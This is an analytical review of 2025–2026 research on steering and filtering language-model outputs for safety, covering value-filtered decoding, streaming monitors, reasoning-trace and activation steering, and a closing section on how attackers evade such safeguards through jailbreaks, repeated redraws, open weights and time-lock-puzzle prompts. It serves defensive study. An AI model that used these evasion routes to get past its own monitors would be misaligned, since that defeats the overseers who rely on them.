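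Reweighting with λ = 5 overshoots, favouring B over A by a factor of exp(5 × 0.96), or about 122, while the exact rule favours B by 98 to 2, a factor of 49. Setting λ to about 4 would fix this pair of tokens, but no single λ suits every pair. For two fairly safe tokens with values of 0.98 and 0.90, the exact rule changes the odds by 9% and λ = 5 changes them by 49%, and a long response contains many such choices. The threshold does not change the odds for that pair, but it loses the 2% of safe responses that start with A.

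### Filtering tokens by value

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, proposed the threshold rule in May 2026 to reduce unnecessary interventions. At each token their method uses the distribution q that solves

minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to q(y_t) = 0 wherever V(x, y_≤t) < c

The solution is the base model's distribution with the low-value tokens removed and the rest rescaled. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability of the tokens that remain. Reweighting solves a looser version of the problem, in which V must reach c only on average. In the example, the average value is already 0.5, so an average requirement of 0.1 would leave the base distribution unchanged.

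With exact values, no unsafe response could get through the filter, because a finished response has a value of 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe, and 0 is below any threshold. There would also always be an acceptable next token if the prompt's value was at least the threshold c. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after the next token, so at least one token leads to a value at least as high. A prompt whose value is below c may have no acceptable first token. The unsafe responses in the experiments must therefore come from errors in the estimated values, from prompts that start below c, or from mistakes by the judge.

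The filter makes an unnecessary intervention when the value of a response dips below c although the response would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens by following the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. Among responses that end safely, these odds behave like a fair game, in which the expected next value equals the current one. *Ville's inequality* says that a fair game that starts at s and never goes negative reaches a level L with probability at most s/L. The odds start at (1 − p(x))/p(x), where p(x) is the chance of a safe response to prompt x, and they must exceed (1 − c)/c for the filter to act. Therefore

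Pr( V ever falls below c | safe ending ) ≤ c/(1 − c) · E[ (1 − p(x))/p(x) | safe ending ]

The average on the right simplifies to (1 − P)/P, where P is the pass rate over all prompts, because prompts with a high p(x) supply more of the safe responses. If P is 86%, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most 1.8% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 16%. Equivalently, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most one safe response for every nine unsafe responses that the base model would have written, and a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most one for each unsafe response.

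### When the value is an estimate

In practice, a small network predicts V from the generator's internal state. Einbinder and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The network's probabilities were wrong by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. With errors like these, the estimated odds are no longer a fair game, and the bound above no longer holds.

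They fix this by choosing the threshold c from data. They run the base model on held-out prompts, keep the safe responses and record the lowest estimated value that each one reaches. They then set c so that at most a share α of these responses falls below it. With 860 safe responses and α = 25%, up to 214 may fall below. The limit then holds for new safe responses however bad the network is, provided the new prompts resemble the held-out ones. But a poor network forces a lower threshold, which lets more unsafe responses through. The limit also doesn't cover prompts from people trying to defeat the filter, since these would not resemble the held-out ones.

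To choose a token, the sampler draws one from the base model and keeps it if its estimated value is at least c. Otherwise it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

The table shows the results on two sets of prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, where 84% and 86% of the base model's responses were harmless. "Unchanged" is the share of responses identical to the base model's. Standard errors are about two percentage points for harmlessness and about 3.5 for helpfulness.

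| Limit α | HH-RLHF: unchanged | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 69.2% | 85.5% | 55.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 95.0% | 47.0% |

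At the 5% limit, the filter changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF responses without making them measurably safer. Changing 5% of the safe responses would account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the changed responses were probably unsafe ones that stayed unsafe. A low threshold lets the model continue with tokens that are only slightly better than the ones it rejects. On both sets, safety clearly improved only at settings that changed more than half of all responses, although the method was meant to intervene sparingly.

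Part of the fall in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted instructions for a crime as helpful if the user had asked for them, and counted refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, exponential reweighting (which they call Controlled decoding) and CARDS, which accepts each candidate token with a probability that rises with the token's value. All four used the same value network. The filter stayed much closer to the base model's responses at a given level of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to the others' or somewhat better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on a third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. When the base model's response was already safe, the other methods made it less safe and less helpful on average, because they intervene everywhere.

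The other methods changed every response, but this comparison overstates the filter's advantage. Two ordinary samples from the base model also differ from each other, so a method that redraws tokens can change the wording without shifting the distribution.

A further test added random noise to the estimated values. The filter was safer than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons, which Einbinder and colleagues present as evidence that it is more robust. The figures don't really support this. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the heaviest noise cut the filter's harmless share from 93.5% to 87.5%, while reweighting scored 79.5% with and without that noise. The filter stayed ahead because it was already safer before the noise was added. The test also used reweighting at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, where even the largest possible difference in value changes the odds between two tokens by only 22%.

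Llama-3.1-8B supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the filter may have learned to avoid what this judge flags rather than what people would call harmful, though the judge agreed with the researchers on 256 of 280 examples. Some responses got worse with filtering. Asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested other topics, while the filtered run added a disclaimer and then began to describe how to make one. In a response about opening fire hydrants, the filter replaced the word "permission" with "authorization", and the response changed from a step-by-step guide to advice against trying. Two near-synonyms should have almost the same value, so that improvement may have come as much from sampling a new random continuation as from the filter's choice of word.

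The study does not compare the value filter with checking whole responses and redrawing the failures. If every HH-RLHF prompt were equally hard and the check were perfect, a single redraw would raise the harmless share from 84% to 97%, slightly above the filter's best result. Both assumptions are unrealistic and favour redrawing, but it is the simpler method and is worth testing before a value filter.

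### Monitors that read the stream and stop it

A *stream guard* is a separate model that reads each token as the generator writes it. *FreoStream* (2026) defines it as a model that outputs a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block) at every step. Many stream guards need only the text, so they work with a generator whose probabilities and internal states are hidden.

A check on finished text can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Lenin and colleagues describe two more errors that can occur when a guard checks text as it streams. The guard may stop a response that would have ended safely, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. Waiting for more evidence makes premature stops rarer but late stops more common.

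In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) present the Streaming Content Monitor, which counts the tokens it judges harmful and stops the response when the count reaches k. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases precision from about 0.84 to 0.98, so there are fewer false alarms, but it lowers the share of harmful responses caught from about 0.99 to 0.91. To train the monitor, they built a dataset of 29,000 responses with a label for every word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a grammar tool then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful.

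The monitor scored above 0.95 on macro F1, an average of its accuracy on harmful and benign responses. On average, it read 18% of the tokens in the harmful responses it stopped. It caught about half of the harmful responses within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%, but it has to read a benign response to the end before clearing it.

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses and then ran them after every token. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, caught 98% of harmful responses but also stopped 37% of benign ones. They attribute such drops in performance to the gap between training on whole texts and judging partial ones, but their data suggest that the classifier was mostly detecting harmful prompts. In the dataset, harmful prompts led to 99% of the harmful responses and 37% of the benign ones. A guard that ignored the response and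 flagged every harmful prompt would therefore catch 99% of harmful responses and wrongly stop 37% of benign ones, for a macro F1 of 78.3, close to the classifier's 78.6. The purpose-built monitor of the same size caught 97% and wrongly stopped only about 2%, so it must have used the response.

### A guard that judges the prompt

Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut while building HaloGuard 2.0, a stream guard with 0.8 billion parameters. They generated 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other never does. A guard handles a pair correctly if it stops only the harmful response.

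The first version of their guard stopped only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe response. A guard that often misclassified responses would sometimes make that mistake, so its absence suggests that the guard's decisions depended on what the two responses share. On the harmful responses, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

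The guard learned this shortcut from its training data. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harm, so the guard could do well in training without learning to find where harm starts. Lenin and colleagues retrained it on 106,043 new responses. Each safe response was paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe ones began safely. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained networks. Across six benchmarks, the mean F1 score on harmful responses rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

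With a score of 83.6, this small guard matches much larger ones that read the complete response, but the score is probably too favourable. Lenin and colleagues designed the second round partly around the first version's errors on the same six benchmarks. They excluded the benchmark responses from the training data, so the guard could not memorise them, but it could still be tailored to the benchmarks.

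Averaging also lost part of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round, the retrained network alone caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through, with a mean F1 of 76.3. The average of the two networks had a higher mean F1, 81.0, but caught only 47.6% of that harm. A service that chose its guard by F1 would therefore have picked the averaged network, which missed more than half of the cases that streaming is supposed to handle.

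Most stream guards look for the point at which the text has already become unsafe, but a guard can instead be trained to predict V. *Predict, Don't React* trains its guard on the expected harmfulness of what may follow. For each training prefix, four language models each wrote four continuations, a safety classifier scored all 16, and the average score became the target. A prefix can then get a high risk score before it contains anything harmful, and an innocent opening such as "The" isn't labeled unsafe just because one text that began with it ended badly.

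On 813 harmful responses, the 8-billion-parameter version stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size that looks for the point where a response becomes unsafe, stopped 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. On harmless responses to alarming-sounding requests, the first wrongly stopped 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%. Using the highest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average raised the first guard's on-time stops to 95.1% and its wrongful stops to 6.8%.

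"On time" is used generously here to mean by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, so the user may have seen that whole sentence. In 91% of the test responses, the harm began in the first sentence, so a guard relying on the prompt could do well. The matched pairs of Lenin and colleagues would better test whether forecasting helps.

Even with perfect forecasts, a forecasting guard that stops a response whenever the chance of a safe ending drops below one half will also stop some responses that would have ended safely. The bound of Einbinder and colleagues applies here too, and limits these to at most one for each unsafe response the generator would have written. That may be acceptable when the guard is blocking instructions for building weapons, but a nuisance when it is blocking mild rudeness.

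Judging the prompt costs more in ordinary use than these tests suggest. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven language models. Roughly half of the prompts carried a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. (Some of the labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions, which is not the same as asking for something harmful, so part of the mismatch comes from definitions.)

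Mishra and colleagues also retrained five existing guards on complete responses and tested them on partial ones. After 30% of a response, the guards reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full-response score on a measure that combines precision and the share of harm caught. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large drop that Li and colleagues found, because the tests differ. Mishra and colleagues made one judgement at each fixed fraction of a response, while a guard that runs after every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. They did not run a complete system that stops responses, and in live use the 30% point can't be identified because the response's final length isn't yet known.

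### When to buffer, stop or steer

Masking is the natural choice when software can check the format token by token, followed by a check that the finished text is complete and serves its purpose. Redrawing whole responses until one is valid is better when valid texts must keep the relative frequencies the model gives them, for instance to estimate how often it would give each answer.

For harmful content, the simplest reliable arrangement is to hold the response back, check all of it, including the ending, and redraw or refuse if it fails. Nobody reads a rejected draft, but users have to wait for the full response. At 70 tokens per second, about the speed in Einbinder and colleagues' tests, a 500-token answer takes seven seconds. The delay hardly matters for a short reply, an overnight batch or text that another program will read. It is also worth accepting when a single leaked paragraph could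 do serious damage.

Streaming and stopping suits live chats with long answers. Almost all of the benefit is a shorter wait, since it saves little computation. At the 3.66% rate of harmful responses that Mishra and colleagues measured, stopping every harmful response after a third of its length would save about 2.4% of the tokens. Some harmful text will reach the user before the stop, and Lenin and colleagues advise services that can't accept this for the most severe topics to hold back a short buffer. A buffer of 20 tokens adds about 0.3 seconds at the same speed. The service should set the buffer's length from its own tests of how many tokens pass between the start of harm and the alarm. Yu and colleagues use a one-sentence buffer, releasing the text sentence by sentence. The service must also decide what to do after a stop, since half an answer and an apology may be worse for the user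 than a short wait for a new answer.

Before buying or training a stream guard, a team should build its own test set that pairs a safe and a harmful response to each prompt, with the harm starting late in some of the harmful ones. A guard can get a good F1 score on a public benchmark by classifying the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues also found that 19.4% of one model's apparent errors on their benchmarks involved wrong labels, so differences of a point or two between guards mean little.

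Steering makes sense when stopping or redrawing would waste too much work, as with a long answer that goes wrong near the end, and when the team has access to the generator's probabilities. It helps most on prompts that get both safe and unsafe answers, because a value filter needs an acceptable token to choose. The value network must also distinguish between continuations of the same prompt. Einbinder and colleagues report that theirs separated safe from unsafe responses very well even in the first quarter of the text, but their scores pool responses to different prompts, so recognising risky requests could account for much of that separation. A network that relied on this would give nearly the same value to every candidate token, like the robot classifier whose output depended on the scene and not the action. A team can test for this by sampling 20 responses to each of a few dozen borderline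 prompts and checking whether the network ranks the safe ones higher within each prompt. Even a network that passes will let some unsafe responses through, so the finished text still needs a check.

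## Steering a model's reasoning before it answers

An output filter normally checks only a reasoning model's answer. Steering the reasoning changes the reasoning trace, or the internal state that produces it, and works only if the change carries through to the answer. A good trace makes a good answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

One way to intervene is to insert or replace text in the reasoning trace. This requires the ability to stop the model, edit what it has written and let it continue, but no access to the network's internals. The other way is to add a vector to the *activations*, the numbers that the network's layers compute for each token. This requires running the model on software that exposes those numbers, which outsiders can usually do only if the model's weights are published. A filter on the final answer needs neither kind of access.

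### Writing into the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes an early and simple form of text insertion. Software watches the trace for a trigger, such as the marker that opens or closes it, or a word like "wait" that often comes before a change of approach. When the trigger appears, the software adds a sentence of guidance in the first person, and the model continues from there. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, for example, the trace would begin with a sentence saying that the answer should contain no commas. Adding the guidance at the start of the trace worked best of the three positions.

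This raised the accuracy of R1-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, by 6.7 percentage points on IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. It also made DeepSeek R1 models refuse more unsafe requests, raising refusals by up to 40 points on XSTest and up to 27 points on SORRY-Bench.

Putting the same reminder in the prompt is easier still and sometimes works just as well. In one test, models had to ignore a stray instruction hidden in the data they were processing. R1-Qwen-32B ignored it 34.8% of the time without a reminder, 46.2% with one in the prompt, 50.2% with a sentence in the trace and 66.4% with both. But for QwQ-32B, the reminder in the prompt did better than the sentence in the trace (36.2% against 31.4%), and for R1-Qwen-14B they tied. Using both gave the best result on all four models tested and lowered scores on the main task by at most 1.2 points.

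### Correcting the first unsafe steps

A fixed opening sentence changes every response, including those that would have been fine without it. In February 2026, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed SafeThink, which intervenes only after an unsafe step in the reasoning, in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. They worked with models that reason about both images and text. Reasoning training had made some of these models much less safe. Attacks from Hades, a set of harmful requests with images, succeeded 19% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL.

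After each reasoning step, SafeThink uses Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, to score the trace on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is at least 0, SafeThink keeps the step. Otherwise it discards the step, inserts a short phrase and lets the model write the step again.

To find the phrase, Ghosal and colleagues showed GPT-4 unsafe traces and asked for corrections of one to five tokens. For each phrase s and partial trace x′, they sampled k next steps and computed

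P_safe(s | x′) = (number of next steps that score at least 0) / k

They also measured KL( p(· | x′, s) ‖ p(· | x′) ), which is how far the phrase moves the model from the next step it would usually write. They wanted the phrase with the smallest divergence among those whose P_safe reaches a required level. The published algorithm sets that level equal to the score threshold, 0, which every phrase meets. "Wait, think safely" had the highest success probability and a low divergence, so they used it in all the main tests without searching again. "Wait, think again" left the scores below the threshold, so asking the model to rethink without mentioning safety was not enough.

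They then allowed corrections only in the first m steps and varied m. In three pairings of a model with an attack set, attack success fell sharply within the first three steps, often within two, and steering longer added little. This doesn't prove that early steps matter more than later ones, because they never tested corrections in the later steps alone.

The table compares SafeThink with other defences, with results averaged over models. An attack counts as successful if GPT-4 finds harm in the trace or the answer of any of three responses. Accuracy is measured on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures. Times are for attack prompts.

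| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% | 7.6 s |
| Empty trace | 31.1% | 54.4% | 4.6 s |
| Very short trace | 31.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 s |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% | 7.3 s |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% | 7.9 s |

Whether SafeThink preserves accuracy depends on its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 cut R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%, because the method then interrupted harmless reasoning. Because MathVista contains math problems, it can't show whether SafeThink makes models more likely to refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous.

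### Could a filter have done as well?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that redrawing a step can't replace the phrase, because a model under attack almost never produces a safe next step. They drew up to 20 candidates for a step, and even the best stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates were enough. But this test starts from a partial trace that may already be leading to a harmful answer, whereas a filter on the finished output would discard the whole trace and start again.

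Their own figures suggest that starting again would often produce a harmless response. On Hades, the unprotected R1-Onevision gave at least one harmful response in three attempts for 69% of requests. All three responses were harmless for the other 31%, so between 31% and 77% of all individual responses were harmless, depending on how many of the three were harmful in the 69%. Some requests may still produce harmful responses almost every time, and a filter could only refuse those.

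Classifier errors are a bigger problem for a filter than for steering. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged safe only about 90% of the responses that Llama-Guard-3 scored above the threshold. A system that redrew until this classifier accepted would therefore deliver harmful text roughly one time in ten. SafeThink's average failure rate was 5.3%, even though it was counted as failing if any one of three responses was harmful. The figures come from different mixes of models and prompts, so this is only a hint that steering does better. That would be plausible because the phrase can make the model more cautious about things the classifier would have missed.

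### Adding vectors to the activations

In May 2026, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, introduced adaptive multi-principle steering, which changes activations instead of text. They use twenty safety principles, covering subjects such as physical harm, privacy and fraud. For each principle k, they average the activations from unsafe examples and from safer rewrites of the same responses, and take the direction from one average to the other:

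v_k = ( μ_safe,k − μ_unsafe,k ) / ‖ μ_safe,k − μ_unsafe,k ‖

When a new request arrives with activation h, they add only the directions for which h is closer to the unsafe average:

h̃ = h + α · Σ v_k, summed over every k with ‖h − μ_safe,k‖ > ‖h − μ_unsafe,k‖

They set the strength α to twice the length of h and make the change once, before the model writes the first token of its trace. Selecting the directions seems to matter. In a test on 20 prompts with the smallest model, the method cut unsafe responses from 12 to 3, while adding all twenty directions every time cut them only to 11.

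The main test used two sets of 2,000 prompts, one from the same sources as the training examples and one from new sources. Two language models judged traces and answers separately. The accuracy column shows the average score on three general tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Prompts | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Same sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 55.2% → 49.6% |
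| | New sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Same sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 74.4% → 72.7% |
| | New sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Same sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 63.0% → 54.4% |
| | New sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 | |

The number of unsafe answers fell in every case, but hundreds remained. Some large losses in accuracy also don't show in the averages. MiMo's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 70.7% to 57.4%, and the smallest model's score on BBH's logic tasks fell from 53.6% to 38.4%.

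The mechanism may be simpler than the explanation in terms of twenty principles suggests. Li and colleagues add the vector to the output of the network's last layer. By their description, no layer follows to pass the change on to later tokens, so the vector can affect only the choice of the first token, and the rest of the trace follows from that token. If this is right, writing the same token into the trace as text should work equally well without any access to activations, but they did not test this.

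Adding the vector at each of the first eight generated tokens reduced unsafe responses from 16 to 3 in the 20-prompt test on the 7B model, compared with 8 after the single change. But the text became repetitive or went off topic, and the judge marked it as safe because it contained no usable instructions.

### Safe traces with unsafe answers

Before steering any models, Li and colleagues had 15 reasoning models respond to 41,000 prompts each, and scored the reasoning traces and answers separately. They call an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a *leak*. For example, when asked about poisoning someone's food, one model considered doses and ways to hide the taste, then refused. They call a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer an *escape*. When asked for "recipes" from a video game, one model reasoned harmlessly about the game's setting, then gave instructions for real weapons.

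Leaks made up 0.02% to 3.05% of a model's responses, and escapes made up 0.03% to 1.69%. Escapes were more common than leaks for six of the 15 models. These shares are small partly because most responses to the 41,000 prompts were harmless.

Steering can make the mismatch between traces and answers much worse. Before steering, MiMo produced more unsafe traces than unsafe answers. After steering, it produced 54 unsafe traces and 161 unsafe answers on the prompts from familiar sources, so at least 107 of the unsafe answers followed a trace that the judges considered safe. The smallest model shows the same effect on prompts from new sources, where at least 184 of the 342 remaining unsafe answers followed a trace judged safe. For the 7B DeepSeek model, traces and answers improved about equally. A service that steers the reasoning and then monitors only the trace could therefore miss most of the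 remaining harmful answers.

A filter that checks only the answer will pass a response whose reasoning trace is harmful, as long as the answer is a refusal. The harmful passage then gets out if the service shows the trace to users, stores it in logs or sends it to another program. The simplest remedy is to hold the trace back until the filter has checked it along with the answer. The check takes longer, but the model generates no extra text unless a rejected response has to be replaced.

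### Choosing sentences by where they lead

Steering vectors usually come from comparing finished answers that show a behaviour with answers that don't. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (June 2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues argued that this comparison picks out the activations that register a behaviour already in the text, whereas steering needs those that indicate what the model will do next.

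To find the second kind, they cut responses off after each sentence, had the model complete each fragment ten times, and recorded how often the behaviour followed. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict that frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence. The probe therefore estimates the value function, like the network used in token-level value filtering, but it does so after each sentence rather than after each token. It identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the behaviour. A probe trained only on finished answers did much worse until the trace was nearly over.

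To steer the model, they have it write several candidates for the next sentence and use the probe to pick the one most likely to lead to the wanted behaviour. This method adds no vector. The table gives the share of responses that showed each unwanted behaviour, before and after steering against it, on 100 test prompts per behaviour.

| Model | Complying with unsafe requests | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Siding with a user who is in the wrong |
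|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70.2% → 29.0% | 61.6% → 28.2% | 69.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.3% → 35.7% | 79.3% → 72.7% | 69.8% → 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.7% → 3.3% | 85.3% → 58.0% | 58.5% → 43.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 52.0% → 32.3% | 86.0% → 77.7% | 66.0% → 39.8% |

On the first model, choosing sentences was about as strong as adding a vector, once Kortukov and colleagues ruled out vectors that spoiled the format of more than 10% of outputs. Adding a vector made the text less likely under the model in 9 of 12 cases, while choosing sentences did so in only one, partly because the model itself writes every candidate sentence. On gpt-oss-20b, the vector was stronger for three of six behaviours but ruined almost every output for the other three. Choosing sentences also broke the required format in 18% of gpt-oss-20b's outputs when used to steer it towards seeking wealth.

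The method generates several times as much text as it keeps. Kortukov and colleagues do not report how it compares with using the same number of tokens to generate several complete responses and having a classifier pick the best. Neither approach helps much when the outcome is settled before the reasoning starts. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 12% and 77% of prompts produced the same outcome in all ten unsteered responses.

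### Why an early push can work and a later one fail

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, studied the timing of steering directly, though not for safety. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that become more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, then strengthened those features on prompts that asked for an answer without explanation.

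Strengthening one feature at the first generated token raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason. The most likely first token changed from an answer, such as a number, to "Let", and an explanation followed. When the change came even slightly later, the effect of strengthening one feature fell sharply towards zero, while the effect of strengthening ten faded more gradually. This is partly because an unexplained answer can be only a few tokens long, so a late change may come after it.

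The same change did little for models that were already reasoning. It raised LLaMA-3.1-8B from 79.3% to 84.1%, the 70B version from 96.1% to 96.5%, and Qwen3-0.6B not at all. The strength of the feature was unrelated to whether an answer was correct. The feature seems to start the reasoning without improving it.

This would also explain why safety steering can work with such a small intervention. These models have already learned to refuse, and one early phrase or token may be enough to start a refusal. When a model is solving a problem, however, a general push towards "correct" doesn't indicate which step to take.

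In October 2026, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tested that kind of push in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, starting with 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, while 10 × 50 − 75 solves the puzzle. The model writes out its search, including its backtracking, so a program can check at every step whether the target can still be reached.

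By the end of a trace, a probe on the activations could tell a correct solution from a wrong one with an AUROC of about 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random correct trace above a random wrong one 94% of the time. But steering the activations along directions linked to correctness did not reliably help. Nwadike and colleagues built these directions in three ways, including by optimising them to make correct answers more likely, and varied the strength, the position in the trace and the part of the network. When they steered the most promising parts, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. Steering at more positions changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

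Results from a tiny model trained on one puzzle are weak evidence of how a large model responds to a safety phrase, and 256 problems are too few to detect a gain of a point or two in any single setting. But no consistent benefit appeared across 236 settings. The study gives strong reason not to assume that a signal that can be read from a model's activations can also be used to steer it. Such a signal may still be useful for ranking finished attempts, though this puzzle doesn't require ranking because a program can check the final expression exactly and ask for another attempt if it is wrong.

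### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares steering with an answer filter that uses the same amount of compute. Only Li and colleagues report harmful reasoning traces and harmful answers separately, before and after steering. Ghosal and colleagues count both but combine them into one figure, so a reader can't tell which improved. Kortukov and colleagues score only the behaviour in the answer.

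A team with its own model can run the missing test. It should give SafeThink and the filter the same classifier and the same total computation, including what the classifier uses. SafeThink runs the classifier after every reasoning step, while a filter runs it once per response and can use the computation it saves to generate replacement responses. People or a separate judge should then score the reasoning traces apart from the answers, on both harmless and harmful requests, and count refusals and broken text as their own categories.

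Until someone has done this, it makes sense to start with a filter that reads both the trace and the answer before the user sees either. If the outputs for some requests almost always fail the filter, a safety reminder in the prompt is the easiest addition, followed by a phrase inserted in the trace. Adding vectors to activations comes last because it needs the most access and has caused the largest measured losses in ability.

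## Testing whether people can get round either safeguard

Most of the failures so far were accidents, such as an arm touching the glass or an innocent request producing a gory picture. A deliberate attacker keeps trying and learns from each failed attempt. How well either safeguard can resist depends first on what the attacker controls.

A company that runs a generator as a service keeps the sampler and the filter on its own machines. Its users can only send requests and read the replies, and the company can limit their attempts, close accounts or change a safeguard quickly. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights faces none of these restrictions and can run the network without either safeguard, because steering and output filtering both leave the trained network unchanged. When a model's weights are published, the safeguards can therefore help people avoid unwanted outputs but can't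 stop anyone who is trying to produce them.

A service that uses a published model falls between these cases. Its users can't switch off the safeguards, but they can study the same generator on their own computers and use the attacks they find against the service. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) assumes attackers of this kind, who know the model's weights and every defence but can act only through their prompts.

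The number of answers or images an attacker needs also depends on their aim. One picture can be enough to humiliate somebody. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers a non-expert who wants a language model's help to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This person needs detailed answers to most of a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore test for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a strategy that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for attackers with some expertise, who may need help with only one step.

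### What each safeguard can observe

An output filter judges the finished output, however innocent the request looked. To get past it, an attacker needs an output that is useful to them but that the filter doesn't recognise. Steering works from an unfinished output, but it can act many times and can use the generator's internal states, which the attacker influences only through the prompt. Steering can also fail by degrees, since a request that favours unsafe content strongly enough can outweigh it, as happened with some pictures under Safe Latent Diffusion.

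Redrawing rejected outputs is useful against accidental violations but can help an attacker. Suppose a prompt makes nearly every output a violation, and the filter misses 10% of violations independently. If the service refuses after one failed check, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time. If it allows up to ten draws, the attacker succeeds about 65% of the time, because the filter could miss a violation on any draw. A service that suspects an attack should therefore refuse early.

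Neither safeguard helps with content that its classifier doesn't detect. For example, the image classifier in *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) has only three categories: safe, nudity and violence. The paper acknowledges that a racist stereotype, however severe, would not trigger the safeguard. Using the same classifier to filter finished images would leave the same gap.

### What the intractability result proves

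Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can be reliable. Their main proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The classic example is to compute

x^(2^t) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to square a number t times, one squaring after another.

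The main theorem concerns filters that read the prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a source of malicious prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The construction hides a puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The harmful instruction is the puzzle's solution, which only the model has time to find.

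The theorem therefore depends on the filter being weaker than the model, since a filter with as much computing time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues see little point in a filter as capable as the untrusted model, because people could use it in place of the model and would still have to make sure it was safe. Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one that uses more computing time than the model, but they require a model built to cooperate with the attackers, using either a secret key it shares with them or the model's own public key.

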